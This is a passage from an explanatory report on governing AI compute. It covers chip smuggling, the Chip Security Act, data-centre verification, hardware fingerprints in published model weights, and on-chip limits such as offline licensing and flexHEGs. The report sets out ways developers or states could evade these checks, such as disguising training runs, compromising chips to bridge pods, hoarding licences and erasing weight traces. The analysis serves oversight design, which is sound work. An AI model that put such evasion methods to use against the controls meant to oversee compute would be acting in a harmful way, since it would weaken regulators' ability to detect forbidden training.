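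At $30,000 per chip, $13.4 million would buy about 450 chips, a thousandth of the estimate that Tavenner cites. The two figures could be consistent, because C4ADS looked at only six months of procurement records and counted only chips named in them. For that reason, it says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Its evidence is more useful for understanding the routes than for estimating the total. Vietnam, for example, has chip-testing facilities, which give traders a plausible reason to send chips there before moving them to Hong Kong.

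A few large importers could matter far more than all these small shipments. C4ADS examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than 300 times the value of the 50 shipments. It found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which does not prove that the chips went there. El Español cites an unconfirmed Reuters figure linking a former Megaspeed director to at least $7.5 billion of chip shipments to Chinese companies. Location checks could help most with importers of this size, because thousands of their chips should be responding from data centres the importers have declared.

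Nvidia disputes that smuggling is significant. A spokesperson said the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA. That figure covers only smuggling that reached court, so it does not measure how much went undetected.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

BIS considered delay checks before Congress took up the idea. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an export authorisation for data centres that required companies to show their chips had stayed in the intended country. BIS named delay checks as one possible way to show this. The authorisation was part of a set of export rules from January 2025, which BIS formally withdrew in November 2026.

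Lawmakers led by Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" within one year of the Act becoming law. The mandate would cover advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. This duty would apply only as far as practicable, with techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law.

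The bill would let the Commerce Department decide which location-checking mechanism to require. The mechanism could use software, firmware or hardware, or it could be physical, and the options include delay checks and periodic on-site audits. Chip manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion. According to the Center for AI Safety, companies would keep the location data themselves and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

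Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. An operator who knows the date can bring chips back for the audit or move incriminating equipment elsewhere. This is a serious weakness if the Commerce Department relies mainly on audits, but the department could fix it when writing the detailed rules. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline too long. If the Act became law in December 2026, the requirement might not exist until December 2027.

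The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could implement chip tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

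Nvidia's products have since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. In late 2025, the company privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from its communication delay with Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as an optional program that customers install themselves, initially for Blackwell chips. The software also monitors the chips' condition and keeps an inventory. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that this software can track where chips are for US government audits.

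The objection that tracking is untested is harder to dismiss. Demonstrations with cooperative customers show that the software can measure a delay, but a smuggler might remove the software, block its connection or try to extract the chip's key. Nvidia's requirement also covers only some buyers. The requirement could help monitor large companies that rent out chips, but the universities in the C4ADS study bought their chips through small suppliers that have no reason to install tracking software.

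Other critics worry about the tracking itself. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that the Act would create an "attack surface", meaning new openings for hackers. It also objects that attaching the Act to the annual defence bill limits debate. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. A simple signed reply reveals much less than a program that monitors a whole data centre, so the security risk depends heavily on what else the software can do. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposal does not reflect how companies build, deploy and move chips.

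As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, or published its final text. The Chip Security Act had cleared its last major obstacle a day earlier, when Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the defence bill. Leaders of both chambers had already approved it. Eastland's sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes to the act and two related bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

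Eastland reports that the Act would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The choice matters because the CSET study found that inventory software is not secure enough. If the Commerce Department accepts an inventory that the chips' owner can falsify, reporting will cost honest companies money but do little to deter smugglers. Requiring chips to send signed replies to independent landmarks, with unannounced inspections where chips stop replying, would make large-scale diversion much harder to hide.

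## Checking what a data centre has computed

A location check can confirm that 10,000 chips are in Malaysia, but not whether they are training a model that their owner has never reported. To find that out, a regulator needs evidence of the work the chips have done. Companies that rent out chips already hold some of that evidence, although a developer who wants to hide a training run can evade it fairly easily. Stronger evidence requires inspectors, new devices or both.

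### Billing records and customer identity checks

Cloud companies record the number and type of chips each customer uses, how long the customer uses them, and how the network connects them. They also measure power and network traffic. Ansari rates these records as usable today, because the companies already need them to bill customers, run their services efficiently and detect fraud.

A regulator can use the records to check how much compute a developer reports. At the 40 per cent utilisation in the earlier example, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about seven million chip-hours. If a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but its cloud bill shows ten million chip-hours, the regulator has a reason to ask about the difference. The report could still be true, because the developer may have used the remaining chip-hours for failed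 experiments, which the EU does not count.

A developer could also rent 2.5 million chip-hours from each of four companies, and none of them would see a customer near the threshold, because each company's records cover only its own machines. A developer that trains models in its own data centres has no outside provider to report on it.

Identity checks make it harder to split a job in this way. Rules modelled on banks' "know your customer" duties would require a cloud company to establish who a large customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. The US executive order of 2023 included identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies. Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours, without needing to look at its data or code, and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold.

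One company can do this fairly easily, but getting dozens of competing companies in several countries to combine their totals is harder. Until they do, a customer turned away by one provider can go to another.

### Power use and workload classifiers

Electricity use gives a rough check on data centres that have no outside customers. Utilities already meter it, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared building. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. A load that small could go unnoticed in a large office building. The 29,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would draw about 250 times as much power as BLOOM's training did.

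An inspector who knows which chips are in the building can estimate compute from power. If the chips are H100s, 37 megawatts is enough to run about 29,000 of them, which could perform roughly 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The estimate would be too low if the operator had secretly installed newer chips that do more computation per watt.

Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial modelling, which also keep large machines busy. No published study has measured how often a power-based check would raise a false alarm.

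Machine-learning classifiers combine several signals to make this distinction. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. The data included the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains job records from a university's computing cluster. The signals were the cluster's power use and network traffic, and each machine's processor and memory use.

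A classifier that is 95 per cent accurate can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if forbidden jobs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of them undeclared training runs, and the classifier identifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 permitted jobs, so only about one flag in six would be correct. That may be enough to decide which customers to call, but it is far too weak to justify a penalty.

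The users in these tests also had no reason to disguise their work. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against developers who disguise training as something else. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across several providers. Ansari therefore considers classification ready for use with cooperative customers, but thinks a version that resists evasion still needs engineering work.

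### Snapshots, transcripts and random inspections

A developer who expects inspectors to recompute part of its work has much less room to lie. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme built on this idea. It is meant to give governments high confidence that nobody uses large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules, without restricting consumer devices or exposing developers' models and data. It works roughly as follows:

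1. Authorities monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked chips.
2. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights (another name for parameters) in the chip's memory.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with enough detail about the code, data and settings to repeat any part of it.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and retrieve their snapshots.
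5. The developer shows which run each snapshot came from, and inspectors recompute segments of the transcript to check that the run really produced those weights.

Recomputing a whole training run would take about as much computation as the original. If the transcript has 1,000 segments, checking ten takes about one per cent as much. Each segment starts from one set of saved weights and has to end at the next, so a developer cannot simply invent a harmless history for a forbidden model. The method builds on proof-of-learning, a technique for proving that somebody carried out the training that produced a model. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat might still design code or data to make a false transcript pass.

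Sampling also keeps the number of inspected chips manageable. Let f be the share of chips that took part in a forbidden run and k the number that inspectors choose. Each choice misses the forbidden run with probability 1 − f, so the probability of finding at least one chip that took part is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If one per cent of chips took part and inspectors sample 300, the probability of finding at least one that did is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million. If a fraction f of chips took part, inspectors have to sample about 3 ÷ f chips for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

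If a country had one million registered chips and a developer used 29,000 of them (2.9 per cent) for a run, inspecting a sample of about 100 chips would give about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The developer could use 2,900 chips for 1,000 days instead of 29,000 for 100 days, which would cut the chance of detection at a single inspection to about 25 per cent. But if inspectors came every 100 days, they would visit ten times during the slower run, and the overall chance of detection would again be about 95 per cent.

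The formula assumes that inspectors choose at random from a complete list of chips. Inspectors cannot select an unlisted chip, so even a huge sample would miss a training run in a secret data centre. The formula also assumes that every chip involved in a run holds a usable snapshot that its operator has not altered. If only half of those chips do, a sample of 300 has a 78 per cent chance of finding a run that uses one per cent of the chips, and inspectors need to sample 600 to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

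The formula also leaves out false alarms. Different processors can round the same calculation slightly differently, so an honest developer's result may not match the inspectors' exactly. If the check wrongly failed one honest chip in 100, a sample of 300 would produce about three false accusations. Inspectors would have to allow small differences without letting cheats hide larger ones.

### Six layers of verification

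Baker and colleagues consider how to check on a state that is determined to cheat. They divide the task into declared and undeclared work. For declared work, inspectors need to confirm that a model and its outputs came from the claimed process, and that the model has the required properties, such as an acceptable result in a safety test. For undeclared work, they need to account for all the computing time in known data centres and make sure there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

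They propose six largely independent ways of doing this, which they call layers:

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most detailed view of what the chips do | Needs trust in suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A comparison of the traffic between chips with the declared job | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
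| Analogue sensors and recomputation | A check that declared jobs are real and account for all the computing | Needs new sensors and usually separate trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Information about any kind of violation, with little preparation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
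| National intelligence | Evidence that a state can gather without the other side's help | Other countries find it hard to check |

The first layer includes the workload certificates described earlier. Network taps are separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips, which should match the job the developer declared. Both sides can examine a tap before anyone installs it, and some versions would work with existing chips. But nobody has yet shown how to prove from this data that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else.

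Inspectors cannot trust a recheck run on the developer's own machines, and the developer will not want to send its model to the inspectors' machines. Baker and colleagues suggest using small trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure. Rechecking a thousandth of the work of 29,000 chips, at the same speed, would take 29 chips.

Sensors such as power meters would then help inspectors check whether the declared jobs account for everything the data centre did. Suppose its power use implies 10²⁴ FLOP a day, but the declared jobs total only 9 × 10²³. The missing tenth would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Estimates from power use therefore have to be accurate to well within ten per cent, or a developer could hide a large training run in the margin of error. Baker and colleagues list the need for better estimates of a cluster's expected useful work as an open research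 problem. Inspectors also need a way to handle repeated operations, which a developer could use to make a declared job look larger than it was.

The other three layers rely on people. If 50 people know about a forbidden run and each has an independent five per cent chance of reporting it, the sampling formula gives a 92 per cent chance that at least one whistleblower will come forward. In practice the chances are not independent, because a state can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once. Baker and colleagues consider how to protect whistleblowers from such pressure, but accept that it is unclear how well these programmes work. Better lie detection could make interviews more useful, though governments could also abuse it.

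Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would cover one another's weak points. Their 2025 working paper is a plan based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, not a test of a working system. They expect that states could get round the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. To limit these dangers, they would monitor only large-scale work, involving thousands of chips for several months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware.

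### Evidence in published weights

Inspectors sometimes don't need access to a data centre, because a published model can preserve traces of the hardware behind it. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026), from the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs, reports the traces of Blackwell hardware that Will DePue found in six Chinese models. DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group.

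Before training, software fills a model with apparently random starting values. It generates them from a single number, the seed, so the same seed and settings always give the same values. A GPU splits this work among parallel workers, whose number depends on how many processing units the GPU has. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The first worker's values go to positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, but to positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40.

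Training changes most of these values but leaves some unchanged, such as those reserved for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged values. He then tested the matches on other weights he had kept out of the search. Four of the six models matched a chip with 152 processing units, the number in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. The other two matched a chip with 148, the number in the B200 and B300.

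With so many combinations, some will match by accident. DePue estimated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The strongest match for each of the six models was 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it.

Tests on physical chips support the statistics. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The opposite happened with the older DeepSeek-V3, where an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving starting values and a B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches. These tests and the correct results for 24 models whose hardware was already known make coincidence a very poor explanation.

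An AMD chip is a more serious alternative. DePue found that AMD's MI300X can produce the same layouts if its operator switches off about half of its 304 processing units. He ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips calculate some starting values slightly differently. Of the 377 surviving values on which the chips disagree, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not get this test to work on the other five models, but he considers AMD very unlikely because the developers would have needed the same odd configuration across the cluster that created the starting values.

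The traces show where a model's starting values came from, but a developer could create those values on one chip and train the model on others. A later model can also inherit traces from an earlier one. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as its Kimi K3, so the six models may represent only five full training runs.

Estimating the amount of hardware requires further assumptions. Unemployment Labs used the 6ND formula and assumed that utilisation was 35 per cent and that the chips that created the starting values also did the training. Its best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs, with a range of 1,000 to 8,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, a range that includes the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This supports the arithmetic but cannot confirm the assumptions about Kimi K3.

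The traces also don't show where the chips were or who owned them. A White House official alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand. Another US official said that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The starting values would look the same whether the chips were in Thailand or Inner Mongolia.

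The official quoted in The Decoder also expected DeepSeek to remove signs of US chips before releasing its model. A developer could overwrite unused values with almost no effort, although weaker traces may remain in other weights. DePue found no recognisable pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The method also works only on models with published weights. It is still useful because many developers disclose little. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public sign of the chips used to train more than 40 per cent of the models studied.

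As of mid-November 2026, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs, though DePue said that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the result, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. The companies had not commented in the sources reviewed for The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

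### What an international agreement would need

An international agreement would need evidence which a state accused of breaking it could not simply erase. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious risk before releasing it widely. Inspectors would have to know that the tested model was the one in use, that the test was genuine and that the state was not hiding other models.

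Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the US, are concerned with hidden data centres. In data centres that both sides know about, the backdoor problem that Harack and colleagues at Oxford raised is a good reason to build taps and sensors from simpler parts that both sides can inspect.

Ansari assessed how close the necessary technology is to being ready. The study groups 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor computing, verify claims or enforce rules. It then rates each on a four-point scale:

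- *Currently deployable*: a working prototype or product exists.
- *Near-term*: the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- *Requires R&D*: the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.
- *Speculative*: the proposal has no clear route to a working system.

The main finding of Ansari's review of published work is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. These include counters built into chips to measure computing, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces limits. Billing records, by contrast, are rated as deployable now, and identity checks as near-term. These ratings could miss progress that companies or governments have kept secret.

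Belfield suggests an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an agreement on secure chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button", with a chip registry, licences and hard limits on computing. Ansari finds that such plans depend on technology that does not yet exist in a sufficiently secure form.

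Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began in January 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Devices outside the chip could be in use sooner because some would fit existing machines, but developers would first have to design, manufacture and test them.

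States that want an agreement sooner could rely less on new technology by accepting more intrusive inspections. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical tools that are not ready. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes also need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make a state's refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what the state was hiding.

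The political obstacle to limiting AI development is that a state which does so may fall behind one that secretly carries on. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that both US and Chinese lawmakers seemed to be retreating from stricter AI rules, partly for this reason. Verification could reduce the fear of falling behind. It might also allow the US to replace some chip export bans with checks on how buyers use the chips, which would give American companies a commercial reason to support verification.

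Even perfect verification cannot make up for a badly chosen rule, such as a FLOP limit that is now too high because algorithms have improved. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the choice of rules as a separate problem that needs its own research.

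## Limits built into the chip

The checks described so far can expose a forbidden training run, but a government still has to stop it. Limits built into the chip would block the run automatically. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) see such limits as useful where the threat of punishment fails, as it may with terrorists who do not fear it or states strong enough to ignore it.

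Researchers have worked out four main designs. A fixed set limits how many chips can work together, and offline licensing limits how long each chip can run. A third design spreads small security blocks across a chip, which would make its licence harder to evade. The most ambitious design adds a second processor that could enforce a wide range of rules.

### Fixed sets

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a limit on their connections also limits the models they can train. In 2024 RAND, a US policy research institute, proposed the "fixed set", in which the manufacturer assigns each chip to a group, called a pod, and authorises it to exchange data at full speed only with the other chips in that pod. A much slower connection links the pod to the outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues,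 2025) adds that the chips should test for altered firmware or extra chips in the pod and stop working if they find any.

Suppose a pod's outside connection carries one gigabyte per second. For a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 2,000 gigabytes and takes 33 minutes to send. If the developer had to do this 10,000 times, the exchanges alone would take about 230 days.

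The limit stops working if developers learn to train with far fewer exchanges, which is the aim of research on decentralised training. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised a few chips could use them as bridges between pods to pass on the combined corrections from all the others. Data might also leave through the connection between a GPU and its CPU, although this would slow training down. Chips in large clusters often fail, and a pod that accepts replacements might also accept an unauthorised chip.

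A more flexible version sets an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect. Chips check one another's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and only a regulator can authorise a higher cap. Encrypted links could enforce the cap, since a chip without the key could not take part. O'Gara and colleagues noted that the H100 can encrypt its traffic with the CPU but would probably need extra hardware to encrypt the fast links between GPUs. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin racks now encrypt those links, so the newest chips may already contain much of what a cap needs. However, that encryption is meant to protect a customer's data from outsiders, and a cap would have to withstand tampering by the chip's own owner.

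### Offline licensing

Offline licensing leaves the connections alone and makes each chip depend on regular permission to run. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip then follows four steps:

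1. When it starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

In Petrie's example, a licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in a week. The chip does not need an internet connection, because its owner can request licences by email. A stolen chip would soon stop working, and a smuggler would have to keep lying to the regulator to get more licences. If a new model turned out to be dangerous, the regulator could also withhold licences from everyone.

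Most software attacks have known countermeasures. Secure boot rejects altered firmware, and a version counter that can only go up prevents the owner from reinstalling firmware without the lock. But a single flawed release could undermine the system, because any chip whose owner never installs the fix would stay vulnerable. Physical attacks, such as tampering with the wires that feed the meter, are harder to prevent. Petrie expects them to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat on thousands of chips. An owner could also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. The regulator could discourage this by issuing new licences only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

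The chip also needs a safe place to record which licences it has used. Petrie guesses that a chip's permanent memory may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. A chip with 100 spare bits that used one per licence could accept a new licence only every 18 days on average over a five-year life. A regulator that wanted to be able to stop chips within a week would need another method, such as having each chip send a nonce for the regulator to sign.

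Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, under the name Intel On Demand, so the basic mechanism works commercially. A regulator should expect much more determined attacks than Intel faces, because a developer who defeated the regulator's lock could train a forbidden model, while a customer who defeats Intel's only saves a fee.

### Security blocks and on-chip metering

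An attacker may need to defeat a licence check in firmware only once on each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block generates its own nonce, and the regulator or other authoriser returns a licence signed for that nonce. The block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, rises with each valid licence, and falls by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the block stops doing a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

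A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. In the main design, the blocks hold only the authoriser's public key, so they contain no secret for an attacker to extract. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If a specialist laboratory had a 99.9 per cent chance of altering each block without damaging the chip, its chance of altering 5,000 blocks without damage would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

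This calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat the blocks one at a time. If all 10,000 share a design flaw, one method may defeat them all. A stolen signing key would also unlock every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs, including one that uses no cryptography, and requiring several parties to sign each licence. Auditors would also have to check the chip's layout for ways to compute without passing through a block. Finally, a fault in the blocks could stop a properly licensed chip from working.

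Security blocks are one form of on-chip metering, in which a chip counts its own work. A cheaper form would use counters that the chip already has. Ansari reports that the H100's include counters for FLOP, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. But these counters are meant for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest owner.

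A meter on a single chip also cannot enforce a compute threshold. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the earlier example, one H100 would take about 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on each chip would never stop a training run. Enforcing the threshold would require adding up the counts from all 29,000 chips in the 100-day run and excluding work they had done on other models.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

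The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let chips do this adding up. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

The design by Petrie and colleagues seals the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor in an enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block it. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It may also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it.

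Each guarantee processor counts training compute by attaching a signed receipt to the results it passes on. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to one model. The processors can add up the receipts and certify that the total is below 10²⁵ FLOP without revealing that it is 9 × 10²⁴. They could also block a run from continuing above an agreed limit, require a safety test during training, or encrypt the finished model so that it runs only on approved devices. A developer might still hide extra compute by disguising it as training data, though Petrie and colleagues think this is probably solvable.

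The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so several parties can control them by jointly signing updates. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the processor accept an update only if a set number of authorised parties sign it, for example five out of seven. Chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. The signatories could then force ever stricter rules on owners. To prevent that, every chip could permanently allow its owner to return to a minimal set of rules, such as only a limit on cluster size.

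The guarantee processor can monitor a chip's computations but cannot determine why someone is running them. If a model searches a program for security flaws, for example, the processor cannot tell whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Ansari adds that a single processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. The enclosure also makes cooling and repairs harder, and its sensors will sometimes be wrong. If each enclosure raised a false alarm once in 100 years, a cluster of 29,000 would have about 290 a year. Destroying a $30,000 chip each time would cost $8.7 million a year, or only one per cent of what the chips cost, but an interruption on most days would be a serious nuisance during a 100-day run.

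Early plans for flexHEGs also included a permanent ban on certain updates, such as any that made chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues now consider such a ban infeasible, at least in early versions. Owners would therefore have to trust the signatories not to introduce these updates.

### Periodic signatures from international bodies

In a January 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin proposed a much simpler form of shared control. All industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Buterin meant this as a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, giving people time to prepare for a dangerous advance in AI.

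Each signature from Buterin's three bodies would be valid for every device, so they could only stop all devices or none. Under Petrie's scheme, whoever signs can cut off a single company or country by refusing to renew its chips' licences. Buterin's design removes the temptation to favour friends and punish rivals, but the three bodies also could not single out a smuggled chip, because the signatures that keep honest owners' chips running would work on it too.

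The number of signatures required affects both the risk that stolen keys keep chips running and the risk of an unwanted shutdown. If all three bodies have to sign, a thief needs three keys to keep chips running against their wishes, but any one body can halt the world's AI hardware, even by mistake. Suppose each body independently fails to sign in one per cent of weeks. At least one signature would be missing in about three per cent of weeks, causing about three accidental shutdowns every two years. With five signatures required out of seven, three bodies would have to fail in the same week, which would happen less than once in 500 years. A grace period of a few days would make accidental shutdowns rarer still, but it would delay an intentional pause.

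### How long until most chips have the limits

Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. A firmware lock could arrive much sooner. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic version would take about three months to develop and a more robust one six months, and that companies could deploy it within a year on both new chips and those already sold. Petrie made this rough estimate without access to the manufacturers' internal designs. Owners would also need a reason to install an update that restricts their own chips, such as a legal duty or the loss of their warranty if they refuse.

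For controls that require new hardware, the important quantity is the share of computing power without them. If total computing power grows g-fold each year and every new chip carries the controls, the unmodified share after n years is:

share = g⁻ⁿ

Petrie cites Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, which makes g about 2.3. After four years, unmodified chips would provide 2.3⁻⁴, or about 3.6 per cent, of the total. If computing power doubled every seven months instead, they would provide about 0.9 per cent. Their share by number of chips would be higher, because newer chips are faster. Old chips also break down or are retired, which would lower the share by either measure.

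Even a small share of unmodified chips can provide a lot of computing power, because companies would keep making them while they developed the controls. At the same growth rate, the stock would multiply by 3.5 in 18 months and by 28 in four years. The last 3.6 per cent could be 28 times as powerful as all the Nvidia chips that existed when development began. Developers could use these chips to train models far larger than today's largest, so regulators would have to track them by other means.

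The formula also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If companies that supply a fraction h of new computing power refuse, the unmodified share becomes:

share = h + (1 − h)g⁻ⁿ

With h at 10 per cent, 13 per cent of computing power would still lack the controls after four years, and the share would never fall below 10 per cent. It might rise, because customers who wanted to avoid the controls would buy from the companies that refused to add them. A US law could require the controls on Nvidia's chips but would have little power over a Chinese manufacturer such as Huawei.

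States that had accepted the controls could still gradually leave an agreement by making unmodified chips again. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, staying is rational if early detection keeps a defector's chance of winning the AI race to 75 per cent or less, racing carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and victory is worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If defeat is worth nothing, defecting at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about as much as staying. A government that valued victory at twice the status quo would defect, so the agreement depends heavily on what leaders believe.

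Several proposals would encourage manufacturers to take part by giving them access to more customers. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would allow companies to export more chips under an existing exception if the chips had features that help prevent smuggling or misuse. CNAS (2024) recommends exempting exports of chips with approved features from new restrictions, along with public funding for research. Looser export rules could persuade Nvidia, which loses sales because of export controls, but they offer nothing to companies outside US control.

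Little of this hardware exists yet. In April 2026, Ansari cited an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no working prototypes. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, commissioned the flexHEG studies of 2025. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a project to build a proof of concept from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Ramiah and colleagues also describe flexHEGs as conceptual, and propose developing fixed sets and offline licensing in parallel. That seems sensible, because both can be developed before a secure enclosure is ready.

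### The dispute over kill switches

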